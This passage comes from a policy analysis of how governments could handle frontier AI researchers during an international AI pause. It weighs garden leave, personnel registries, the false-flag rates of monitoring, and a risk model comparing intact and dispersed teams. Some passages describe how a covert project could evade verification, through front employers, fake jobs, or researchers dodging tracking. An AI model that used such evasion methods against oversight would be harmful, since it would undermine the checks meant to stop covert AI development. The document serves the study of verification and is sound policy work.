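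The main complaint about these clauses in normal times, that they slow innovation, also matters less in a pause. The FTC estimated that a national ban would raise patenting by 20% to 34% a year, mostly because people would carry ideas to new companies. The Department for Business and Trade found no consensus among economists about the effect on innovation. If the FTC is right, though, restricting movement slows the spread of know-how, which governments would want in a pause.

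### People who leave instead

Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found in *Regional Disadvantage?* that after Michigan began enforcing non-competes, inventors became more likely to leave for states that did not enforce them. The effect was strongest among inventors with more collaborators and more influential patents. A national scheme could similarly push abroad the researchers a covert project would most want to recruit.

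Emigration should be rarer than moves within the country, because moving from San Francisco to Abu Dhabi requires a visa and moving from Detroit to San Francisco doesn't. But many frontier researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere and can go home whenever they like. Paying researchers during their leave would help, since an unpaid non-compete leaves them with bills and no income. It may help less than one would hope, though, because some DeepMind staff received full pay during their leave, and the former employee's complaint was about the damage to their career.

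Where people could go matters more. Michigan's inventors moved to places that had good jobs and the freedom to take them. If the United States and China both enforced the pause, most of the world's large AI clusters would be covered by it, and researchers who emigrated would find few machines to work on. The risk of losing researchers is much greater if only some countries pause. *We're not ready*, an online essay on pausing AI, warns that a campaign for a pause might lead to this outcome, with many researchers moving elsewhere to continue scaling up AI. Garden leave in only one country would give them another reason to leave.

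### One year of leave in a five-year pause

If a pause lasts five years and a government puts a team of 500 on garden leave for the first year, daily teamwork ends at once. Members no longer review one another's code, and inspectors lose a workplace where they could have placed auditors. But the members still know one another, most live in the same city, and they have plenty of free time. The public body that pays them has each member's address and bank details.

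If the government broke the agreement in month six, it could probably recall most of the researchers within weeks, because they would have no new jobs to leave. In the earlier hypothetical example where the chips are ready, a restart would take four months, with two to recall the staff and two for the shakedown. An intact team would need three months and a dispersed one 11. During the year of leave, then, the researchers would be more like a reserve the government could call up than a dispersed team.

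In month 13 the payments and the personal ban end together, with four years of the pause left. All 500 people enter the job market on the same day, and any covert recruiter will have known the date for a year. Staggering the end dates would help a little.

Researchers would also lose less skill on leave than one might expect. Like the earlier estimates of skill decay, the table uses the rough assumptions that individuals lose about 1.4% of their know-how a month without practice and that permitted AI work would eventually keep them at 70% of their former level. It leaves out the team's shared routines, which would deteriorate in every row but the first.

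| What the 500 people do | Know-how after 1 year | After 5 years | Cost of leave at $1 million a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted AI work together throughout | 95% | 83% | None |
| One year of leave, then permitted AI work | 85% | 78% | $0.5 billion |
| Four years of permitted AI work, then one of leave | 95% | 73% | $0.5 billion |
| Leave throughout, with no AI work | 85% | 44% | $2.5 billion |

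A year of leave at the start of the pause lowers know-how by five percentage points at the end, because four years of related work make up for most of the loss. A year of leave at the end would have a larger effect, but few people would agree to stop useful work in year five. For leave to wear skill down much, it has to last the whole pause and the ban has to be broad. Under a narrow ban, people on leave could take permitted AI jobs, and their know-how would end up close to the 83% in the first row.

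A short leave could still be worth paying for. In the first months of a pause, researchers would probably get the most job offers and the verification authority would probably be least ready. A year in which no researcher needed a job would give the authority time to set up. This is a much weaker claim than saying the leave would erode the team's ability.

### Enforcement

A researcher on leave at home would be at least as hard to monitor as one who had taken a new job. They could advise a foreign project by video call or run experiments on a few rented chips. The public body could stop their pay if it found out, but that would take luck or a tip from someone who knew. Requiring researchers to report their whereabouts could help, but they could lie.

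The best answer is to enforce the rule mainly against employers and chip owners, because a company that runs a large cluster has more to lose than an individual and is much easier to find. Governments have also shown they can reach their own people abroad. In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence before its citizens and residents could support advanced chip-making in China. Within days ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers there. This worked because ASML was a large company that wanted to obey American law. Such a rule would not deter a covert project, and it would do little to deter a researcher who never meant to return home.

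### Consent

DeepMind's researchers signed their contracts before the restrictions applied to them. A national scheme would begin after people had chosen their careers, and a government that simply imposed it would be ordering thousands of people out of their profession because of what they knew.

A government could instead make garden leave voluntary. Researchers who accepted would receive the money and take on the personal ban, and those who refused would only have to obey the general law of the pause. But the people most tempted by a foreign job would be the most likely to refuse. The government could partly avoid this problem by requiring every company with a large cluster to put a garden-leave clause in the contracts of its frontier staff now, to take effect if a pause began. New staff would then know what they were agreeing to, though existing staff would have to sign or leave.

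### Freedom of occupation

Even with consent and full pay, a long ban may take away working years that researchers can't get back. A researcher who does no frontier work from age 28 to 33 loses the years in which many scientists do their best work. A pause of several decades, which MIRI's drafters think possible, would end a researcher's career.

European human rights law might limit how far a state can keep people out of private jobs. In 1999 Lithuania barred former KGB officers for ten years from public service and a range of private jobs, including in banking and communications. Two of them challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2004. The court accepted that a state could demand loyalty from its own officials, but it found the ban on private jobs disproportionate. It noted that the law did not properly define those jobs and came years after the men had left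 the KGB.

A carefully designed scheme for AI researchers could avoid most of these faults. It could begin as soon as frontier work stopped, apply only to a defined set of jobs, pay researchers properly, and require the government to justify it again every year. But two of these features would weaken the leave as a safeguard, because the narrow definition would let people stay in practice and the annual review would give a covert recruiter a date on which the ban might end.

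## Registries of key personnel

Under a personnel registry, former frontier staff could take any lawful job but would have to report it, a much lighter duty than garden leave. A registry would add little while a team stayed together, because the employer's payroll already shows who works there. It would matter more after the team dispersed, because an agency with a list of former members could connect departures from different employers, each of which would see only its own.

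### What an entry would contain

Nobody seems to have published a detailed design for a registry of AI researchers. A minimal entry would list a person's name, their old team, their speciality and dates there, and their current employer and country. People would report a new job within a couple of weeks and confirm their details once a year. The agency running the registry could compare these reports with tax or payroll records and ask about any gaps.

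The easiest rule would be to list people by their past jobs, for example anyone who worked for at least three months on training a model above the treaty's limit. MIRI's draft treaty is broader. It covers researchers who have worked on restricted topics and those now working in "adjacent areas", which could include many academics and people who build medical AI. The treaty's technical body could also redefine restricted research, so people might be listed for work that wasn't restricted when they did it.

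People could leave the list after a fixed number of years without relevant work, or after a successful appeal. The list could be kept by a national agency, which would know its own labour market, or by the verification authority, which other countries would trust more.

### Two versions of MIRI's Article IX

MIRI's Article IX deals with verifying limits on research. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, suggests monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues keeps employment status but drops whereabouts. It also assigns the United States and China to interview researchers and supply auditors, whereas the website's version assigns these tasks to an international agency. Both versions make employment monitoring optional, so neither requires the parties to keep a registry.

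A duty to report only job changes is far less intrusive than one that also covers whereabouts. Most people change jobs every few years, and the tax office usually finds out anyway, whereas tracking location requires daily reports or electronic monitoring. Location data would reveal more, since someone registered as a consultant in Lisbon might be working at a hidden site elsewhere. But a person willing to join a covert project would presumably also be willing to evade electronic tracking by leaving their phone behind.

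Under anti-doping whereabouts rules, elite athletes in a registered testing pool must give authorities an overnight address and a one-hour slot when they can be tested for every day. Three failures within 12 months count as an offence. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the French version of these rules in 2018. Athletes can leave the pool by retiring, but researchers who change careers still know how to train a model.

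Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists, as a precedent for monitoring employment. The precedent is weak because the center knew only about the scientists it funded, and only about what they did on the days it paid for.

Scher and Thiergart briefly discuss tracking personnel in MIRI's 2024 report on verification, where they list it among the methods for locating AI chips. They include experts in chip design and manufacturing as well as AI researchers. A country would struggle to build its own advanced chip industry in secret without such people. Scher and Thiergart mention "various measures" for confirming that these experts are not helping a covert project, but do not specify any.

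Koopmanschap and Barten also treat employment monitoring as a way to find hidden sites. They expect satellites to find most undisguised sites with the power of 10,000 H100 chips. A hundred such chips would fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. Employment records would be most useful for finding sites too small for satellites to recognise, but those sites need the fewest people.

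In Scher's 2026 catalogue, high-risk individuals would have to declare themselves to the verification authority and accept monitoring, which amounts to a self-reported registry. The catalogue has no separate entry for tracking employment.

### The duty on former American intelligence staff

The closest working model is an American law on intelligence staff who later work for foreign governments. The original version, *Reporting of certain employment activities by former intelligence officers and employees* (U.S. Code, 2021), dates from 2014. It required people in certain sensitive posts to sign an agreement that, for two years after leaving the post, they would report any such work when they accepted it and every year afterwards. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*, it was unclear whether a specific incident had prompted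 the rule.

Congress made the law much stricter in 2022. Under the current U.S. Code, the duty to report has no end date, and anyone who deliberately fails to report can go to prison for up to five years. Besides the 30-month ban on foreign government work, the law now permanently bans such work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. In 2024 Congress made exceptions easier to get. An agency head can now grant a waiver of up to five years if the job would not harm national security.

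The law attaches the duty to posts, which would also be sensible for AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees* tells agencies to consider what secrets a post gives access to and for how long, and to review their lists periodically. Staff who learn that their post is covered get 30 to 60 days to opt out of the post. People on an AI registry created at the start of a pause could not have that choice, because they would already have done the work.

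The American duty is also narrow, covering only security, intelligence or military work for foreign governments or for organisations they control or largely fund. A former officer who joins an ordinary bank does not have to report the job. An AI registry would have to record such jobs, since a covert project could use a bank as a front.

Registries depend on people reporting honestly. In September 2021 three former American intelligence and military staff settled charges over hacking work they had begun in 2016 for a company in the United Arab Emirates. It isn't clear whether all three had a duty to report this work. But the public learned about the hacking programme from Reuters journalists, and prosecutors relied on laws about hacking and arms exports. A reporting duty can still help, because a missing report is easier to prove than secret work.

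### Chemical plants and Iraqi scientists

Scher mentions declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for record-keeping. States declare plants, their owners and locations, and the chemicals they make or use, but do not have to list their chemists. The convention does require a list of named people, but these are the inspectors, whom a government may reject. The convention is therefore a better precedent for a register of data centres than for one of researchers.

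Iraq had to name its scientists in December 2002, when Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, requested a list under a Security Council resolution. Dawn's *Iraq drafting requested list of scientists* reported that the list was to run from the top down to scientists and engineers. On December 28, the inspectors confirmed in a joint statement published by the IAEA (2002) that Iraq had supplied more than 500 names from its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes.

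Iraq's list looked incomplete. Blix told the Security Council in January that the list had about 400 names outside the nuclear field, while earlier inspectors had interviewed or read about more than 3,500 people. By March, Iraq had offered to provide more names in particular areas on request, according to the British government's Iraq Inquiry. Investigators found after the invasion that Iraq had no active weapons programmes, so the missing names had not been evidence of hidden weapons.

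Blix could judge the list only because the inspectors had other names to check it against. An AI verification authority could prepare for a similar check by saving the contributor lists of published models before a pause began. It would still know little about staff at companies that do not publish such lists, or about people who joined after a company's last list.

### Ten offenders among 5,000 people

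Suppose ten of 5,000 people on a registry join a covert project. The agency checks everyone's reported job once a year. Its check catches 95% of the offenders but also flags 5% of everyone else, perhaps because they are on parental leave, have founded a company with no website, or have moved abroad. Then:

share of flags that are correct = c × x ÷ [c × x + f × (N − x)]

Here N is the number of people on the list, x the number of offenders, c the share of offenders the check catches, and f the share of innocent people it flags. On average the agency would correctly flag 9.5 people and wrongly flag about 250, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct. If it listed all 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and there were still ten offenders, about 0.3% of its flags would be correct.

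In the table, the agency also runs a second check, with the same error rates, on only the people the first check flagged. The top row assumes that three of the ten offenders are among the 150 most important researchers.

| People listed | Offenders on the list | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct | Share correct after a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | 2.9 | 7 | 28% | 88% |
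| 5,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 250 | 3.7% | 42% |
| 70,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 3,500 | 0.3% | 5% |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes the two checks' errors are independent. Both may wrongly flag someone who lives abroad and works for a tiny start-up. A 95% catch rate is probably too high as well, since a state running a covert project could give its recruits convincing false jobs.

Scher cites a 2003 National Research Council review of polygraphs that considered a similar problem, using a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If the test were lenient enough to fail only about 40 innocent people, it would miss eight of the spies. Scher still thinks lie detectors could be useful, because even an unreliable signal can help investigators decide where to look next.

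The same is true of a registry if a flag leads to a phone call instead of an arrest. At two working days per flag, the list of 5,000 would keep two or three investigators busy for a year, and the list of 70,000 about 32. The harm to innocent people would build up, however. If errors fell at random, 23% of innocent people on the list would be falsely flagged at least once in five yearly checks, though in practice the same people might be flagged every year.

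Looking for groups would work better than looking for individuals. Suppose the agency divides the 5,000 people into their 500 former working groups of ten and investigates only groups with at least three flags. About six innocent groups would reach three flags by chance. If the ten offenders came from two groups, five from each, both groups would almost certainly reach three flags too. About a quarter of the investigated groups would then contain offenders, whereas fewer than 4% of flagged individuals would be offenders. The method would miss offenders who left their groups one at a time, but they would take fewer shared routines with them.

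### A list that spies would want

A covert recruiter with access to a registry would learn who has which skills, and perhaps who has just lost a job. Much of this is already public, because companies publish contributors' names and researchers post their work histories online. The registry would add confirmed, current information, including about people who had tried to avoid public attention.

Governments have trouble protecting personnel records. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Being named can also be dangerous. A 2007 UN Security Council resolution placed sanctions on two Iranian nuclear scientists, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Abbasi-Davani survived a bombing in 2010, and assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020. Iran has blamed UN sanctions lists and IAEA interviews for exposing its scientists,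 although the attackers probably had better intelligence of their own.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) points out that information about where key staff are or what they are doing could help verify an agreement but might also make a state feel less secure. For chips, the paper describes hardware that would let inspectors monitor a machine without learning exactly where it is, but there is no obvious equivalent for people.

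MIRI's draft would make this problem worse. Article IX requires sensitive information to be kept confidential where possible, but Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, including registers, unfiltered. If that body kept the registry, each country's intelligence services could read the names and specialities of the other's researchers.

One solution is for each country to keep its own list of names and give the verification authority only a code, a speciality and a job status for each person. Inspectors could pick 50 codes a month at random and ask to meet those people within two days. If ten of the 5,000 people registered had joined a covert project, the inspectors would have about a 70% chance of picking at least one of them within a year.

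This would protect researchers from foreign spies and could still reveal people who had left without their government's knowledge. It would be much less effective against a government running its own covert project, which could leave names off the list or bring someone back for the meeting. Inspectors would need an independent list to notice missing names, as they did in Iraq, and that list would need protection too.

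### The burden on everyone else

In the example, 4,990 of the 5,000 people on the registry have done nothing wrong. They would have to report to the government for years because of a skill they acquired legally. Employers might avoid hiring them to save trouble, leaving more of them out of work and open to other offers. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification measures for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. A government with a list of experts who must explain every change of job would obviously be tempted to misuse it.

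A shorter list would reduce the burden and make each flag more reliable. But in the example, a list of 150 people would leave out seven of the ten offenders, and those seven might be the engineers a covert project needed most. A law could also stop officials such as immigration officers and tax inspectors from using the registry for their own purposes. Researchers who accepted a stipend or garden leave would already be reporting to whoever paid them, so the registry would add little to their duties.

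Expiry dates for registry entries would also help. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register everyone with access to them, and each person's approval lasts at most three years. Those approvals cover people who still have access, however, whereas an AI registry would track people who had lost it. Their skills may fade slowly, so if entries expired after two or three years, many people would leave the registry while they could still help a covert project. For intelligence staff, by contrast, Congress has replaced a two-year duty with a permanent one.

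### Newcomers and AI researchers that are not people

A registry of former frontier staff would miss anyone who learned the work later. After German Jewish chemists arrived in the United States, newcomers accounted for the rise in American patenting, and a covert project could train newcomers too. More generally, Harack and colleagues point out that a state can give a credible account of what a known team does but can hardly prove that no other team exists.

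The agency could add to the registry people who take permitted jobs on large clusters, since those jobs would teach some of the same skills. This would cover newcomers who learned these skills lawfully, but it would make the list longer and produce more false alarms. It would miss people whom a covert project had trained from the start, though few of them would have had a large cluster to practise on.

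As AI systems take over more of the research, a registry will have fewer absences to detect. It might stay useful longest against projects that spread training over thousands of ordinary computers, because Baker and colleagues expect those to need many accomplices. For other projects, it would make sense to change who is on the registry. An engineer who can copy a capable model's weights, or a technician who can divert a few hundred chips, may eventually matter more than a pre-training specialist who can do neither.

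## How the length of a pause changes the choice, and arrangements between the two

Keeping a team together may be safer than dispersing it in a one-year pause but riskier in a ten-year pause. As long as the team stays together, its government could break the agreement and restart the team's work. After dispersal, the risk that former members will staff a covert project should be highest at first, when their skills are fresh, and then fade.

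### A model of the two risks

Suppose an intact team carries a constant yearly risk, h, of a forbidden restart. Dispersal carries a yearly risk of a covert project staffed by leavers, which starts at d and fades at rate k. Over a pause of T years, the yearly risks add up to:

risk with an intact team = h × T

risk after dispersal = (d ÷ k) × (1 − e^(−kT))

The total risk with an intact team keeps growing as a pause lengthens, while the total risk after dispersal levels off at d ÷ k. In an invented example, h is 1% a year, d is 3% a year and k is 0.5 a year. The yearly risk after dispersal then falls by 39% a year, about as fast as Lockheed lost know-how by Benkard's estimate. Over one year, the total risk is 1% with an intact team and about 2.4% after dispersal. Over ten years, it is 10% with an intact team and about 6% after dispersal. The two totals are equal at about 5.6 years, so dispersal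 is safer only for longer pauses.

Each row of the table changes one assumption. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Intact, 1 year | Dispersed, 1 year | Intact, 10 years | Dispersed, 10 years | Dispersal safer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.4% | 10% | 6% | 5.6 years |
| Know-how fades slowly (k = 0.12) | 1% | 2.8% | 10% | 17% | 23.5 years |
| Know-how does not fade (k = 0) | 1% | 3% | 10% | 30% | Never |
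| Monitoring halves h | 0.5% | 2.4% | 5% | 6% | 12 years |
| h rises by 0.2 points a year | 1.1% | 2.4% | 20% | 6% | 3.7 years |

The result depends heavily on k, which nobody has measured for AI researchers. At the lower rate of forgetting considered earlier, 1% a month, dispersal would look safer only if a government expected the pause to last more than 23 years. Monitoring favours the intact team only if it lowers h by a larger proportion than d. If inspectors halved both, the lines would still cross at 5.6 years. If a government was so untrustworthy that h reached 3%, dispersing its team would be safer from the first day.

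AI systems may also come to replace the staff. Suppose only a fifth of each original risk still depends on staff, and the pause carries a further risk of 2% a year whatever they do. The total risk over ten years is then 22% with an intact team and about 21% after dispersal. The two totals are still equal at the same pause length as before, but the choice of policy now makes little difference.

Governments might not know the pause's length, T, when they have to decide. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, describes an indefinite halt that would last at least a few years and end when a condition is met, such as progress in alignment or working lie detectors. If the pause has the same chance of ending every year, dispersal becomes safer once the expected length passes four years. This threshold is lower than the 5.6 years for a pause of known length because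 the average includes some very long pauses, in which an intact team does much worse.

### Why the yearly risks may grow

The assumption of a constant h is doubtful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly restarts at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. If the follower restarts after a year, it would therefore need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7, even though neither country's AI had advanced during the pause.

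When the leader has less time to respond, it needs inspectors who are more likely to catch a breach early, and those inspectors cost more. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. Gan chose the costs and the value each government places on survival and control, so this figure isn't a forecast. The mechanism is more believable than the figure, and it would make h rise during the pause.

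The harm from a restart could also grow with the length of the pause. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that chips built up during a pause would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down. An intact team would be available to use them. If a restart did twice as much harm as a covert project staffed by former team members, dispersal would be better for any pause longer than about 21 months.

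But more chips and better methods would also help covert projects. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* warns that the longer a pause lasts, the greater the risk that someone secretly develops superintelligence. Former staff forget, but better hardware may make what they remember more useful. So k is the rate at which they forget minus the rate at which their remaining knowledge becomes more useful, and it could be close to zero. The case for dispersal in a long pause is therefore strongest if the treaty also restrains chips and research.

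### What the model leaves out

The model counts only breaches, so it leaves out the benefit of being able to resume lawfully. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a first phase of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and a member that saw an outsider start building one should be free to stay ahead.

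Legal freedom to restart would not be enough if the staff had gone. In the earlier example with chips ready, an intact team could restart within the notice period, but a dispersed one would be seven months late. On the other hand, Finke points out that developers who expect a fixed term to expire could prepare beforehand. An intact team could do this much more easily, so h might rise sharply in the last year.

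Countries also differ. A country without a frontier team has no team to restart, but it might recruit people who leave teams elsewhere. A government that trusts its own intentions will estimate its own h as near zero and its rival's as much higher, so it will want to keep its own team together and see its rival's dispersed. Countries that are nearly equal have the least room for error. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

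Some people will leave whatever the policy. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, John Jumper left it for Anthropic, and Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Top researchers told Axios that they care about access to computing power and influence over what gets built, and a pause would reduce both. If a tenth of an intact team's original members left each year while their skills were fresh, their departures would add almost five percentage points to the team's ten-year risk. Dispersal would then become safer than keeping the team together after 3.8 years.

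### Moving whole teams to permitted work

A government could keep a team together but change what it does. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a version of this in 2026. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving existing models to customers, building new applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

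IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines that include plans for reallocating researchers and keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP does not think automation justifies such a shift yet. The policy would be milder than a training pause, since AI could still improve faster than it does today. The proposal leaves the hard staffing questions to the guidelines, such as who would move, whether they could refuse, and whether colleagues would move together.

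*Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) proposes banning work on AI that improves AI but letting companies train specialist models for fields such as biology and mathematics. The essay's guess is that putting a frontier model's whole budget into biology would multiply the model's biological abilities by 10 to 100. Companies would have less reason to cheat, because they would still have a profitable business.

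The essay concedes that this pause would be harder to enforce than a blanket halt. Inspectors would have to check which data and training tasks each large run used, and a company could argue that practice in AI research also helps a model do biology. Staffing is also a problem, because a team that trains huge biology models does almost everything a frontier team does, so its restart time might be close to zero. The team would be content, well paid and easy to find, but h would depend almost entirely on how well inspectors could check its data.

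### Whether safety work keeps the same skills alive

Safety work could occupy an idle team, but it covers many different jobs, and some would preserve more frontier skill than others. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each would preserve.

| Permitted work | Frontier skills in use | Frontier skills left idle |
|---|---|---|
| Testing existing models for dangerous abilities | Running models at scale, some post-training | Pre-training |
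| Studying how models work inside | Designing small experiments | Most large-scale engineering |
| Training existing models to behave safely | Nearly all of post-training | Pre-training |
| Training new models without dangerous knowledge | Data selection, pre-training, diagnosing faults | Little, except at the largest scale |
| Serving models to customers | Running clusters, finding hardware faults | Choosing data and training methods |

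Training new models without dangerous knowledge is valuable safety research, but it requires pre-training from scratch. IFP reports that developers can leave out a very small fraction of the training data and get a model that is generally capable but weak in a chosen area, such as making viruses more dangerous. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a team could do this only in small runs unless the technical body authorised a larger one. Most other safety work would maintain post-training skills but let pre-training skills fade. That is not very reassuring, because post-training skills are the ones a small covert project could use most.

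Safety research can also improve capabilities. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to contribute to both, which would make it hard for a regulator to separate the two. They would instead make companies publish the code and results from their safety computing, with limited exceptions, so that any advance would help competitors just as much. The requirement would start at about 5% of a company's computing power, low enough to be harmless even if the company used it all for capabilities, and could later rise to 25%. In their projections, they assume that this 25% would advance capabilities as much as 5% used directly for capabilities research.

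Publishing the research removes its commercial advantage, but the researchers still get the practice, and covert projects can read the results. Banning research altogether would not stop a team from preparing either. Lifland and colleagues also consider a pause in which companies may use their computing power only to serve outside customers. They note that a company might generate training data for later use, and that its engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

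Safety work still has an advantage over idleness that isn't shown in the skills table, because people may want to do it. Researchers who think their work matters are less likely to leave, so covert projects would have fewer people to recruit. If the pause is to last until alignment research succeeds, having several thousand experienced people work on that research could also end it sooner.

### Splitting up the training group

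A company could keep everyone on the payroll but break up the group that trains models. For example, ten pre-training specialists might join ten different application teams. Inspectors would still have only one employer to visit, but the specialists would start to lose their shared routines.

This would do little to slow a restart, because the company could put the group back together within days. In the example with chips ready, the restart time would rise from three months to four if recalling the group took no longer than recalling an intact team but the shakedown took two months instead of one. A stricter version would spread the specialities over several companies, so that no employer had both the people who choose the data and the people who link the chips. A single company would then have to recruit from the others to break the pause, which inspectors should notice. A government that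 ordered the breach could still bring them all together.

Splitting up a team may be most useful for making violations of the pause easier to detect. Members of an intact team would normally share a code repository or meet every morning. Once they have separated, they have little innocent reason to do either, so an auditor who sees them doing so has grounds to ask questions.

### Releasing staff in stages

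In the basic example, after 2.2 years the yearly risk from dispersal falls below the 1% risk from an intact team. This suggests keeping the team together until then and then releasing it. Over ten years the total risk would be about 4%, compared with 6% for immediate dispersal and 10% for never dispersing.

But this works only if know-how fades while the team is together. If permitted work kept everyone's skills current, the leavers would be as useful to a covert project after 2.2 years as on the first day, and the total would be about 8%, worse than immediate dispersal. A government that plans to release a team later should therefore give it work unlike frontier training, but that conflicts with the aim of a quick lawful restart.

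The release could be gradual. At 20 people a month, a team of 500 would take 25 months to disperse, and inspectors could follow up on each departure. Post-training specialists might go last. However, the risk of a restart might not fall in proportion to the number of people who leave. The first 100 departures could make little difference if everyone essential stayed, while losing even a few essential people could reduce the risk a lot.

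### Matching steps by rival states

A country that unilaterally disperses its team gives up some of its ability to respond to a breach. In the main example of Gan's model, the agreement holds for 18.9 months if the leader can restart at once, 14.8 months if restarting takes one month, and 10.9 months if it takes two. By the same calculation, the agreement would hold for about seven months if an intact team needed three months to restart, and about four months if a split group needed four. If the leader's team had dispersed and needed 11 months, the agreement would fail from the start.

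If the follower's team had also dispersed, it would take longer to restart, and the two delays would roughly cancel out. Reciprocity therefore matters more for dispersal than for any other staffing policy. The countries could disperse their teams in small steps. Each might reassign a tenth of its frontier staff, let the other side interview some of them, and continue only when both had finished. If one country stopped halfway, the other would then have lost one step rather than its whole team.

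Equal steps are hard to define. If about a fifth of the 5,000 frontier staff are in China, a tenth of each workforce is about 400 people in the United States and 100 in China. Equal numbers of departures would shrink China's teams much faster. Even equal shares could have unequal effects if one country's essential people were harder to replace, or if its government could call them back more easily.

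Plan A offers a model for matching steps, though it concerns computing and capabilities, not staff. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what those companies were doing, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Astral Codex Ten explains that the United States and China would raise the ceiling on capabilities at the same time and rate. If the deal failed, chips built after it could be destroyed, either through switches the rival controlled or because the chips were located in a third country. There is no humane way to do the same to a trained team, so staffing steps would have to be reversible in another way, such as letting both sides reassemble their teams on the same notice.

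Countries could also do equal amounts of safety research. If they could verify this, the pause would become safer and each would have more to lose by ending it. In Gan's example, this extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months. But Gan assumes that safety research would not speed up a later breach. If the research keeps teams in practice or improves capabilities, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the extension would be shorter.

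The U.S. and Chinese governments already have a forum where they could discuss such steps. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to a White House announcement reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the dialogue's purpose more modestly, as an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI. IFP suggests using the talks to draw up common guidelines for automated AI research and compare verification methods. If those guidelines included plans for reallocating researchers, each government could at least learn what the other intended to do with its teams before either had to move anyone.
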